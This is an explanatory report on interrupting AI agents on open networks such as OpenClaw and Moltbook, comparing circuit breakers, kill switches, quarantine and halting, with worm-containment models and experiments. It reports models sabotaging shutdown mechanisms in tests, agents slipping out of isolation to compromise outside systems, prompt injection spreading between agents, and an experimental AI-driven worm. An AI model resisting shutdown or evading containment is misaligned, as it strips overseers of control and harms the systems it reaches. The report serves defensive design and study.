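# Circuit breakers and distributed emergency stops for open networks of AI agents

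## What does it mean to stop agents on an open network?

Circuit breakers and distributed emergency stops are ways of interrupting AI agents on networks that no single company runs. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as calling tools, sending messages or spending money. If an agent misbehaves on one company's platform, the company can mostly solve the problem by closing the agent's account. On an open network, the power to interrupt an agent is divided among many parties, including the company that rents out the model, the person whose computer runs the software, and the websites the agent visits. Usually, no single party can stop everything the agent does. Designs proposed for this problem or borrowed from other fields are meant to make this divided power usable without handing it to a central platform.

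The harness is the software that runs the model, holds its credentials (passwords, keys, login tokens) and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it. The model provider is the company that serves the AI model the agent depends on. In an open agent ecosystem, agents run by many operators interact through shared protocols, and no single party admits or removes them.

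### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The best-known example so far dates from early 2026 and is only half open. OpenClaw is a free harness that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes its gateway program, which runs on the user's own computer, keeps its data there and connects a model to 15 or more messaging services. No central server stands between user and agent. The user can choose Anthropic's Claude, a model from OpenAI, DeepSeek or xAI, or one that runs locally. Users can add abilities by installing "skills", packages that they share through a registry called ClawHub, which held more than 5,700 of them in February 2026.

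Moltbook, by contrast, is a single website. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum on which only agents may post. An operator installs the Moltbook skill, which adds an instruction to the agent's recurring checklist to fetch the file heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) traces the file's history through archived copies. Agents were at first supposed to check in every four hours, and from 5 February every 30 minutes. Not every agent kept to the schedule, and one early study that Weidener and colleagues review found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts. The arrangement is still strange, because a large number of programs on private computers took their instructions from one web page.

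It is hard to say how many agents are on Moltbook. By 5 February the platform claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents, but researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented. The share of agents that a given stop would reach therefore differs almost ninefold depending on whether it is calculated from registered or active agents.

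An assessment of Moltbook's first 72 hours flagged 506 attempts at prompt injection, which is text written so that a model treats it as an instruction. In *Lessons from Moltbook*, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that a forum of agents makes this worse because one agent's output is the next one's input, so a single malicious post can spread through the whole population.

Both projects are still running. Meta bought Moltbook in March, and on 1 October the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, only 214,000 of them linked to a human, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). Moltbook's documentation still recommends that agents visit every 30 minutes. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would move to an open-source foundation, according to NewsGhana's *Anthropic Ends Free Third-Party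 Access for Claude Code Subscribers* (2026). In September, InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported that version 2.0 had been released.

### The layers an agent depends on

An agent such as OpenClaw needs several things at once in order to act, and different parties hold them.

| Layer | Who could interrupt it | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
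| Model | The model provider; for a local model, only the operator | Agents on other providers' models or on local ones |
| Harness | The operator; the developers, through an update | Old versions and modified copies |
| Host machine | The operator, an employer, or the cloud company that rents out the machine | Copies of the agent on other machines |
| Credentials | Whoever issued each key or login | The agent, with every other key it holds |
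| Registries | The registry's maintainers | Skills that operators have already installed |
| Tools and services | Each website or service, for itself | The agent's work everywhere else |
| Payments | Card issuers, banks and the operator | Free services, prepaid credit, some cryptocurrency |
| Network | Internet providers, hosting companies, firewall owners | A local model acting on its own machine |

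Of the options listed, only switching off the host machine reliably ends everything a given copy of an agent is doing. But the person who can do this is usually the operator, who may be asleep, unaware of the problem, or responsible for the harm.

Control is most divided at the credential layer. An OpenClaw agent may hold keys to an email account, a model provider, a chat service and Moltbook, and each issuer can revoke only the keys it issued. Credentials can also leak to outsiders. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that Wiz had found a misconfigured database exposing 1.5 million Moltbook login tokens and private messages, some of which contained OpenAI keys in plain text. Moltbook could cancel the login tokens, but only OpenAI or the keys' owners could cancel the OpenAI keys.

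According to Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab*, the ClawHub registry contained hundreds of skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and delivered malware. Deleting such a skill from the registry prevents new installations but doesn't remove copies that people have already installed, because skills are local packages.

Agents may spend money on harmful things, and they also cost money to run. NewsGhana put the model usage of one OpenClaw agent running for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000, at the prices providers charge developers. An operator's card issuer could therefore eventually cut off a busy agent's access to its model by declining the charges. It could not block cryptocurrency payments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 distinct Ethereum addresses in Moltbook's posts and comments, of which 3,529 had a confirmed transaction history.

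### Which single action would have stopped the most?

Moltbook's maintainers had the most control over activity on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the effects of their mild interventions by comparing the days before and after each change to the instruction files. On 8 February the site capped new accounts at 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March a rewritten heartbeat file included a rule against posting merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell 48%.

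These comparisons have no control group. The percentages are also rough, because the number of new accounts per week nearly tripled across the February change and the March figure rests on four days of data. The shifts in volume are still hard to explain without the rule changes, but the effect was not always the intended one. On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a post became visible, and it also loosened its rules on following other accounts. Daily posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled. Because both changes came on the same day, we cannot separate their effects. Under the February cap of three posts, the average new account still made 3.57, so some accounts were getting past the cap.

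If Moltbook had gone further and replaced the file with an instruction to stop, or taken the site down, the forum would presumably have gone quiet within the hour. But the agents would have kept reading email, running commands and answering messages on WhatsApp, because none of that passes through Moltbook. Some might also have kept following instructions they had picked up there, because an OpenClaw agent can edit its own local checklist. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security firm Irregular, warned that a malicious post could be copied into that checklist and that the agent would then treat the text as something its owner wants.

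A new heartbeat file would also have missed agents that do not follow the heartbeat. Exame found three accounts in 2026 that posted very regularly, about every three minutes, although the public limit is one post per half hour. It could not establish whether they had exemptions. Such accounts probably run on schedules set by their operators, so suspending them would work better than rewriting instructions. Suspending a few accounts would also stop much of the posting, since ten accounts produced 52% of the posts in Exame's sample from June to September, against 6% for the top ten in the viral phase. The easiest effective way to stop agents on the site therefore changed within a few months.

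A model provider could have stopped agents running on its models everywhere, not only on Moltbook. Claude powered many of the agents on the forum, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic. If that guess is right, Anthropic could have stopped most OpenClaw agents by refusing their requests, until their operators switched to another model.

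Something a little like this happened at noon Pacific time on 4 April 2026, when Claude subscriptions stopped covering use through outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's Claude Code, had announced the change publicly only the day before, in a post that The Indian Express reproduced in *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026). The reason he gave was capacity, not safety. Operators could still use Claude by paying per use, and Steinberger noted that OpenAI and several Chinese companies still supported OpenClaw. Because the change was in effect a price rise, it is weak evidence about how many agents a refusal would stop, but it does suggest that a provider can single out one harness and change its terms at short notice.

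OpenClaw's developers had less power than either. They could publish an update, but operators decide whether to install it, and anyone can copy the code and remove whatever they dislike.

### Stops inside one organisation

For comparison, security companies began selling kill switches for agents in 2026. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, announced one on 3 November. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator triggers the switch, which ends the running agent, prevents it from restarting on the chosen machines and removes its access to the customer's network. Every use is logged. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* mentions related products from Nvidia and Microsoft.

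The product did less at launch than the announcement might suggest. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported that it could block an agent's access to its models through a gateway, but that controls on employees' computers, in cloud services and over identities were still in development. In a companion release, CrowdStrike (2026) argued that tools which watch only the network can't monitor an agent once it runs a local model. A stop that works only at the gateway seems to have the same gap until the version for individual computers arrives.

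Even a finished version would stop only agents within the company's own systems. The company already manages the machines, the network and the accounts, so it controls most of the layers in the table, but it has no such control over a stranger's agent. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally. He advised firms to control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. The article also raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer stops an agent embedded in purchased software, which applies even inside one firm.

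Ariel Parnes of the cybersecurity company Mitiga made a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He said that stopping an agent is easy compared with working out, in time, which one to stop. That seems right, and the problem is worse on an open network, where whoever notices the harm often can't act on it.

### Circuit breakers and emergency stops

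A circuit breaker is a rule, fixed in advance, that slows or pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Moltbook's cap on new accounts is a simple case: after the twentieth comment of the first day, no more comments. An emergency stop is a decision that one or several parties take during an incident to end activity. CrowdStrike's administrator makes such a decision. (Either may end the agent's operation, which is halting, or merely cut its connections to others, which is quarantine.)

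Circuit breakers and emergency stops differ in when people exercise judgement. With a circuit breaker, people debate the threshold beforehand, and nobody needs to be awake when activity crosses it, but the rule responds only to the quantity it measures. In October 2026, Instagram took the No Kings protest movement's account offline for about 90 minutes while activists were mobilising across the United States. According to Garbage Day's *Meta just accidentally confirmed it's blocking Claude*, Meta's head of communications said the system had mistaken the account for a bot after a Claude-based tool began reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. The movement's spokesperson disputed this, saying they had posted only a few times that day. If Meta's explanation is correct, an agent triggered an automatic threshold, and the people it was working for lost access to their account.

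An emergency stop lets someone look at the case before acting. It also requires someone with the authority to act who is reachable and willing, and on an open network several such people may have to agree.

### Five yardsticks

This report uses the same five measures, defined below, to compare stops as different as a rate limit and a provider's refusal. These are working definitions, not an industry standard.

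- Coverage is the share of the harmful activity that a stop reaches. A refusal by Anthropic would reach agents running on Claude and none running on DeepSeek.
- Stop time runs from the start of the harmful activity to its end, including detection and decision. A new heartbeat file can take 30 minutes to reach an agent, and that comes on top of however long it took someone to notice the problem and write the file.
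- Selectivity is how far a stop spares activity that is not harmful. Refusing all OpenClaw traffic because some agents send spam would also disable the ones that manage their owners' calendars.
- Durability is how long stopped activity stays stopped before it resumes elsewhere or in another form. Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main forum on 14 February, and daily crypto posts there fell by 83%; in the week after the changes of 25 February, such posts made up 53% of the forum, against 15% the week before.
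- Concentration of control is how few parties must act, or refuse to act, to decide whether a stop happens. Whoever ran Moltbook's server could change the heartbeat file alone, whereas switching off the host machines would have taken some 17,000 owners.

A high score on the last yardstick can be both useful and dangerous. Moltbook could change the behaviour of so many agents overnight because one party controlled the file. Irregular saw a danger in the same arrangement, because a maintainer, or an intruder with the maintainer's access, could have used the file to send harmful instructions to every connected agent.

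## When is isolating an agent better than halting it?

Someone who wants to stop an agent usually has options besides switching it off. A website can limit how many requests it accepts from the agent. An operator can withdraw one of the agent's passwords, disconnect it from other agents, or freeze it in the middle of a task and look at what it was doing. These interventions stop different harms, and some destroy evidence.

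| Intervention | Harm it ends | What keeps running | Evidence left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Harm that depends on volume, such as spam | Everything, at a lower rate | All of it |
| Removing permissions | Whatever the withdrawn key or tool made possible | The agent, with its other keys and tools | The agent's memory, and often a log of failed attempts to use the old key |
| Cutting connections | Spread to other agents and new harm to outside services | Work on the agent's own machine | Memory and files, unless the agent alters them |
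| Suspending with state preserved | New actions by that copy | Instructions already sent, and other copies | A frozen record of memory, files and unfinished tasks |
| Terminating | New actions by that copy | The same as for suspending | Logs and saved files, but not working memory |
| Undoing effects | Damage that is still reversible | The agent, unless someone also stops it | Little, if the repair overwrites damaged records before anyone copies them |

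### Why an abrupt halt can do damage

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes four paradigms of interruption and argues that most stopping does not work like a single off-switch. Termination looks like the safe choice because it is final.

The escalator is the simplest case. Anyone can see the danger and may press the red button, and pressing it usually makes riders safer. But in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. A needless emergency stop can also throw riders forward and injure them.

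The second paradigm is the process plant. Nobody can simply switch off a refinery, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals in check, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. The third paradigm is the railway, where stopping one train endangers the next. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the driver behind.

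Agentic AI, Perez's fourth paradigm, can combine all these difficulties, and a capable agent may also work around the stop. He acknowledges that the evidence for this comes mostly from contrived tests. In one set of experiments, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, but models resisted shutdown in only about 16% of cases in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios. His advice holds however common resistance is. A stop should target the harness, its credentials or its connections rather than rely on telling the model to stop, because a model can act only through its harness.

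The worst accident Perez describes began with a sensible shutdown. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. With the locomotive off, the air brakes gradually lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Halting an agent may cause harm in the same way if the agent is keeping a cooling system within its limits or moving money into an account before bills fall due.

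### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Suppose a wholesaler's agent has told the bank to pay a supplier $40,000 but hasn't yet recorded the payment in the accounts. It has also told the supplier's agent that the money is coming, and that agent has booked a lorry. If someone terminates the wholesaler's agent now, the bank still makes the payment and the lorry still sets off, but the accounts show an unpaid invoice, which a restarted agent might pay again. An opinion piece in Gulf News uses a similar example and advises checking whether the payment is pending, has completed or can still be stopped.

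Quarantine would not recall the payment either, and it would stop the agent from telling the supplier's agent to wait. Suspension at least leaves the unrecorded payment visible in the agent's memory. The best response is probably to first withdraw the agent's access to the bank, which prevents a second payment, then ask the bank to hold the first payment, warn the supplier, and suspend the agent.

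Halting an agent abruptly during a data migration can do damage. Suppose an agent has moved 600,000 of a million customer records to a new database, deleting each batch from the old one as it goes, and has asked another agent to switch the company's website to the new database at midnight. Terminating the first agent leaves the records split between two databases, perhaps in the middle of a batch. The switch will still happen, and 400,000 customers will disappear from the website. A more careful operator would cancel the switch, withdraw the permission to delete, let the current batch finish and then suspend the agent. This takes longer, which is tolerable if the agent has made a mistake but reckless if it is copying the records to a thief.

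Preparation makes both cases easier. Perez proposes delaying when dangerous actions become final, so that a bank holds a transfer before settlement and a database keeps deleted records recoverable. He would also keep essential records where the agent cannot reach them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term rollback for tools that void or undo an agent's actions. They point out that rollbacks help even if few parties adopt them, whereas identifiers for agents work only if other parties recognise them. That is an advantage on an open network, but a rollback can generally undo only what its owner controls, so the wholesaler can correct its own accounts but still has to telephone about the lorry.

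### How many connections must be cut?

Isolation matters most when one compromised agent can compromise others, for instance by forwarding a malicious instruction that they follow and forward in turn. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adapts the standard mathematics of epidemics to this case. Let *d* be the average number of agents to which a compromised agent passes the instruction before it recovers or is contained, and let *q* be the probability that a recipient adopts it. Each compromised agent then compromises R = *d* × *q* others on average. When R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

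A quarantine that cuts a share *c* of the spreading contacts reduces R to R × (1 − *c*), which is below 1 once *c* exceeds 1 − 1/R. It must cut more than two thirds of these contacts if R is 3, and more than 90% if R is 10.

Cutting just enough contacts to bring R below 1 still allows a fair amount of harm. If R′ is the value of R after the cuts, one compromised agent leads on average to 1/(1 − R′) compromised agents in total, counting itself. Starting from R = 3, cutting 70% of contacts lowers R′ to 0.9, which gives an expected total of ten compromised agents. Cutting 80% lowers R′ to 0.6 and the expected total to 2.5.

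Milder interventions reduce how many contacts must be cut. Rate limits and faster detection both reduce *d*, and filters that make agents less likely to adopt a forwarded instruction reduce *q*. If a filter halves *q*, an R of 3 becomes 1.5, and cutting just over one third of the contacts is enough.

The formula assumes that agents mix evenly, that R stays fixed during the outbreak, and that agents find no way around the cuts. It also ignores how fast the outbreak grows. The assumption of even mixing is especially poor for a network like Moltbook, where ten accounts wrote about half the posts in one sample. Wu and colleagues account for unequal contacts by replacing the single R with a table of which agents compromise which others. A small invented example shows how much difference this makes.

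Suppose one agent in ten is a hub that compromises 21 others, while each ordinary agent compromises one. The average is still 3. If hubs are no more likely than other agents to receive the instruction, R is also 3, and hubs cause 70% of new compromises. Quarantining the hubs lowers R to 0.9, while quarantining a random tenth of the agents lowers it only to 2.7.

If hubs receive contacts in the same proportion as they make them, as busy accounts often do, seven in ten recipients are hubs. R is then 0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 1 = 15. Cutting two thirds of all contacts at random, which the simple formula recommends for an average of 3, lowers R only to 5, so the outbreak keeps growing. Quarantining the hubs lowers R to 0.3. Targeted isolation can therefore work with far fewer cuts, if somebody can identify the hubs and has the power to disconnect them.

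Nobody has measured R for a real population of agents. Wu and colleagues say that doing so would require experiments on instrumented groups, and that R cannot be determined from tests of a single handoff.

There is better evidence that isolation can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a security test with about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. According to Perez, they communicated anyway through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not modify. About 700 of them went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

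Wu and colleagues found a leak in mini-SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents. Its default settings put two supposedly separate environments on the same network, and a program in one could read a file from the other. Turning off the receiving environment's network access closed the path, and programs inside it kept working. But closing network paths may not be enough. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that agents also pass messages on through summaries and shared memory, so a harmful instruction can remain after the connection that delivered it is closed.

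### What happened when researchers isolated agents

*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on simulated groups of agents that exchanged messages for three rounds. Some agents were attackers from the start, using misleading text, malicious tools or poisoned memories. Others began harmless and became "infected" when the attackers persuaded them.

One experiment compared defending only against the attackers with defending against the agents they had infected as well. When the infected agents remained, the rate of successful attack after three rounds was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for malicious tools. Isolating the original source can therefore come too late, because the agents it has already infected keep infecting others.

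INFA-Guard uses a trained classifier to label agents as attackers or infected. It replaces the attackers with copies of a harmless agent and uses a language model to clean up the infected agents' replies. Zhou and colleagues compared it with two methods from 2025. G-Safeguard looks for suspicious agents in the network of messages and cuts their links, while AgentXposed, in its "kick" mode, expels suspicious agents. The figures below give the share of agents behaving maliciously or wrongly after three rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model.

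| Defence | Misleading text (general-knowledge questions) | Malicious tools | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 67.5% | 38.3% |
| AgentXposed, kick mode | 49.0% | 50.3% | 25.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| INFA-Guard | 23.3% | 2.1% | 6.1% |

The methods in the table also differ in how well they detect attackers, so the table does not prove that replacing agents is better than isolating them. Kick mode, for example, may have done worse than no defence on a set of maths problems (35.7% against 18.0%) because it expelled the wrong agents. In a more informative test, Zhou and colleagues removed different components of INFA-Guard, and performance fell most without the replacement and correction step. Their explanation is that intact links let correct messages reach the agents that attackers have misled.

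INFA-Guard also reduced the share from 17.3% to 9.2% in groups of 50 agents. But the guard can read every message and replace any agent's model, memory and tools. No party has that much access in an open agent ecosystem, where a stranger who wants to contain an agent can usually do little more than cut its links.

### Can a quarantined agent still harm its host?

A quarantined agent keeps running, so it could still delete files, encrypt a disk or damage backups on its own machine. The risk depends on where its model runs. An agent that reaches its model over the internet cannot make new decisions once it is fully offline, although its harness may finish commands it already has. An agent with a local model can keep making them. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to cut both an agent's network access and its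 link to the infrastructure running its model.

Defenders of quarantine can reply that it is easier to reverse than halting. Reconnecting a healthy agent takes little work, while terminating one may lose hours of unsaved progress. Reversibility matters when an alarm or an order turns out to be false. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's.

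Isolation is reversible, which limits the harm from isolating the wrong agent, but reversing it does not recover files that a compromised agent destroys while in quarantine. Suppose one alarm in five is correct, a compromised agent would do $10,000 of damage to its host during quarantine, and wrongly halting a healthy agent costs $1,000 more than wrongly isolating it. Isolation then costs an average of $2,000 per alarm, and halting costs $800. If the damage to the host would be only $2,000, isolation costs an average of $400 and is the better choice.

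Suspension avoids much of this dilemma, because a frozen agent cannot damage its host and its operator can still resume it. However, it requires control of the machine, which outsiders don't have. On an open network, it makes sense for other parties to isolate the agent at once and for its operator to suspend it as soon as someone can reach them. Outsiders can then reasonably act on weaker evidence than the operator would need to terminate it.

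### When is it safe to release an agent?

Aviation regulators let grounded aircraft fly again only after proof of a repair. Perez notes that regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the 737 MAX in 2019 before the accident investigations had finished, and set no date for a return to service. Airlines could resume flights once they had made the required changes. Stock exchanges, by contrast, often reopen after a fixed number of minutes. Requiring proof of repair seems better for a compromised agent, since waiting does not remove a malicious instruction from its memory.

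Simply resuming a suspended agent could be dangerous for the same reason. Wu and colleagues gave models the record of a task in which another model, altered to weaken its refusals, had been about to do something harmful. They told the models only to continue. Across four model set-ups, the models carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of the 20 scenarios, compared with 0–5% when given normal tasks. They also did so more often than when asked directly for the same harm. Each scenario ran only once per condition, and the histories were artificial, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The gap is still large enough to suggest that investigators should keep the frozen memory as evidence and that the released agent should start without it.

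Cleaning the agent involves more than restarting the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends rebuilding its stored state, revoking its credentials and restoring data from protected backups. It argues that these steps can work before anyone fully understands what triggered the attack. The operator also has to settle the agent's unfinished payments and scheduled jobs, or the new copy may repeat them.

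In Wu and colleagues' model, recovery gives no immunity, so the same instruction can compromise a cleaned agent again. Releasing agents also restores contacts, which can push R back above 1 while compromised agents remain. It therefore makes sense to release the least connected agents first and the hubs last, and to start each one with few permissions and a low rate limit.

On an open network, no single party can order all of this. The operator decides when to restart the agent, and each service that cut it off decides separately whether to accept that the problem is fixed. A service that can't inspect the agent could treat it as a newcomer, with limits like those Moltbook applies on an agent's first day.

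## How fast must a response be to contain something that spreads?

The threshold calculation in the last section gives the share of contacts that a quarantine must cut, but not how soon. The best evidence on timing comes from computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help. Researchers have tracked real worm outbreaks almost minute by minute.

### How a worm grows

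A typical worm tries internet addresses at random. At first, nearly every vulnerable machine it finds is still clean, so the number of infected machines doubles at a steady pace. Later, more and more attempts reach machines that already have the worm, and growth slows. The logistic equation describes both phases:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here *i* is the infected share of all vulnerable machines, and β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The solution is an S-shaped curve, i(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(t − T))), where T is the time when half the vulnerable machines are infected. While *i* is small, growth is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/β.

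Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings.

| Doubling time | Example | Time from 1 machine to 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | Slammer (2003) | 2 minutes 18 seconds |
| 37 minutes | Code Red (2001) | 10 hours |
| 2 days | A hypothetical AI-driven worm | 32 days |

These times assume that growth never slows. If there are only 75,000 vulnerable machines, then under the logistic equation the worm reaches half of them after 16.2 doubling times and 90% about three doubling times later.

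Code Red fits the equation well. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, and the equation predicts that it would reach 90% of that number in 13.3 hours.

The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), but growth later slowed. At the initial pace the worm should have reached 90% of its targets in under three minutes, but it took about ten because it ran out of bandwidth. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to wait for replies from the addresses it tried. Slammer fitted into a single small packet and needed no reply, so each infected machine sent copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. After roughly three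 minutes the copies were competing for the same links, and some networks had shut down under the load.

People reacted quickly by normal standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the type of traffic that Slammer used. This relieved the congested links, but Moore and colleagues found that it did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier.

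### What would have contained Code Red?

*Internet Quarantine* examines how fast and how widespread a containment system must be, whatever technology it uses. The simulation has 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, and each infected machine tries ten random addresses a second. Because a worm spreads much faster than average if it happens to find many vulnerable machines early, the researchers ran each scenario at least 100 times and reported the infection level that 95% of outbreaks stayed below after 24 hours. They called containment completely effective if that level was no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines.

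"Internet Quarantine: Requirements for Containing Self-Propagating Code" compared two strategies for containing a worm. With address blocking, participants refuse traffic from machines on a list of infected addresses. With content filtering, they refuse traffic that matches a signature of the worm, whoever sent it. The first simulations assumed that all machines took part and received each warning at the same time.

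Address blocking worked only if the system reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. The worm made ten attempts a second from each infected machine, and at that rate it needed 20 minutes on average to find a new victim. If the system blocks each machine sooner than that, each infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

Content filtering could take two hours to respond and still contain the spread. Address blocking has to catch each infected machine separately, but content filtering has to react only once because one signature describes them all.

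Faster worms leave much less time to respond. If a worm makes 100 attempts a second, address blocking must react within 3 minutes to keep it from infecting more than 10% of its targets, and content filtering must react within 18. (Elsewhere the paper gives 18 minutes for a 1% limit, but 10% fits its equation better.) At 1,000 attempts a second, content filtering must react within about two minutes.

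The team then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They mapped the 11,582 networks that made up the internet on the day of the Code Red outbreak and tested content filtering with a two-hour reaction time. When the customers in a random 75% of these networks filtered their own traffic, Code Red still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. When only the 20 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that crossed their networks, it reached a minority of the vulnerable machines. With the top 40 providers filtering, it reached less than 5%.

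Those 40 providers did better than thousands of smaller networks because they also carry other people's traffic. The ten largest were on 88% of the paths between vulnerable machines. So the scheme that worked best also gave a few dozen companies the power to decide what the rest of the internet could receive. That trade-off between coverage and concentration of control may well apply to today's internet and to a network of agents, though the map is from 2001 and the number 40 probably doesn't apply to either.

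Even large providers cannot make up for missing coverage by reacting faster. Against a worm making 100 attempts a second, *Internet Quarantine* found that the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, even if they reacted in less than a second. A few paths between machines avoided all 100 providers, and the worm was fast enough to spread that far through them.

### A brake on every machine

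This kind of containment requires someone to detect the worm and tell everyone else. In 2002, Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed a simpler measure called the virus throttle. It lets a machine communicate freely with the few others it has contacted recently, but puts requests to contact any other machine in a queue, which releases about one a second. Ordinary programs seldom contact many new machines in quick succession, so their users hardly notice the delay. A worm tries to contact many new machines quickly, so its requests pile up. A long queue is a sign of infection, and the machine can then pause the program responsible.

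The throttle acts as a separate circuit breaker on each machine. It works without anyone having to recognise the worm, agree on a signature or issue an order.

The throttle slows an outbreak but does not end it. *Internet Quarantine* estimated that installing one on every machine would slow the spread by up to a factor of ten, with growth still exponential. A tenfold reduction would stretch Code Red's doubling time from 37 minutes to about six hours. The throttle would have slowed Slammer more, from a doubling time of 8.5 seconds to over nine hours, because Slammer sent out copies about 4,000 times as fast as the throttle allows.

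Throttles help much less when only some machines have them. If half of all machines had throttles that cut Code Red's attempts to a tenth, the average rate would fall only to 55% of the original, and the doubling time would rise to 67 minutes. With 90% adoption, the doubling time would be a little over three hours.

A harness could apply the same idea by limiting how many new recipients an agent may message in an hour. That would slow an agent that has picked up a malicious instruction from a stranger, but not one whose operator wants it to spread the instruction, because the operator can remove the limit.

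### Conficker, and the machines nobody cleaned

Some worms leave people time to organise a response. Conficker, which began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, depended on later instructions from its creators. Every day, infected machines calculated the same list of 250 domain names and checked those domains for commands. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could produce each day's list in advance.

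In February 2009, Microsoft, several security companies, domain registries and ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, announced a joint effort that became known as the Conficker Working Group. Its members registered or blocked the domain names generated by the Conficker worm before the worm's creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day under more than a hundred top-level domains, many of them national ones such as .uk. The group then needed registries around the world to cooperate but had no authority to compel them. Each infected machine tried 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single overlooked name could have let the creators reach about 1% of the machines that day.

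The group largely kept the attackers from using those names to command the network, although the later version could also pass updates directly between infected machines. Cleaning the infected computers went badly. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, long after the attackers had abandoned them, and no clear effect from national cleanup campaigns. A registry can block a domain without asking the owners of infected computers, but cleaning those computers requires hundreds of thousands of people to act when they may not know anything is wrong.

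Code Red had shown the same weakness on a smaller scale. It took sixteen days to fix the underlying vulnerability on most of the infected machines, and thousands still had it after six weeks.

### How fast do AI-driven worms spread?

In 2026, two research teams reported experiments with worms that use a language model to work out how to enter each machine. Neither team released its worm onto the open internet.

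*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm released on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines at the University of Toronto. The worm ran on a freely downloadable model small enough for a single graphics processor (GPU). Across 15 seven-day runs, it gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 machines and launched working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of attempts to gain that access succeeded, but other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

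Reaching half the network took about five days. The team attributes the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls that each target required, and expects faster spread as models become cheaper to run. Growth was roughly linear at first, so it would be unwise to apply a doubling time from this trial to a larger network.

The test conditions strongly favored the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could be reached from every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The copies also shared a pool of GPUs outside the simulated network, so Guan and colleagues warn that a worm starting with one GPU might spread more slowly than the one they measured. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. However, the team deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, which a criminal would presumably add.

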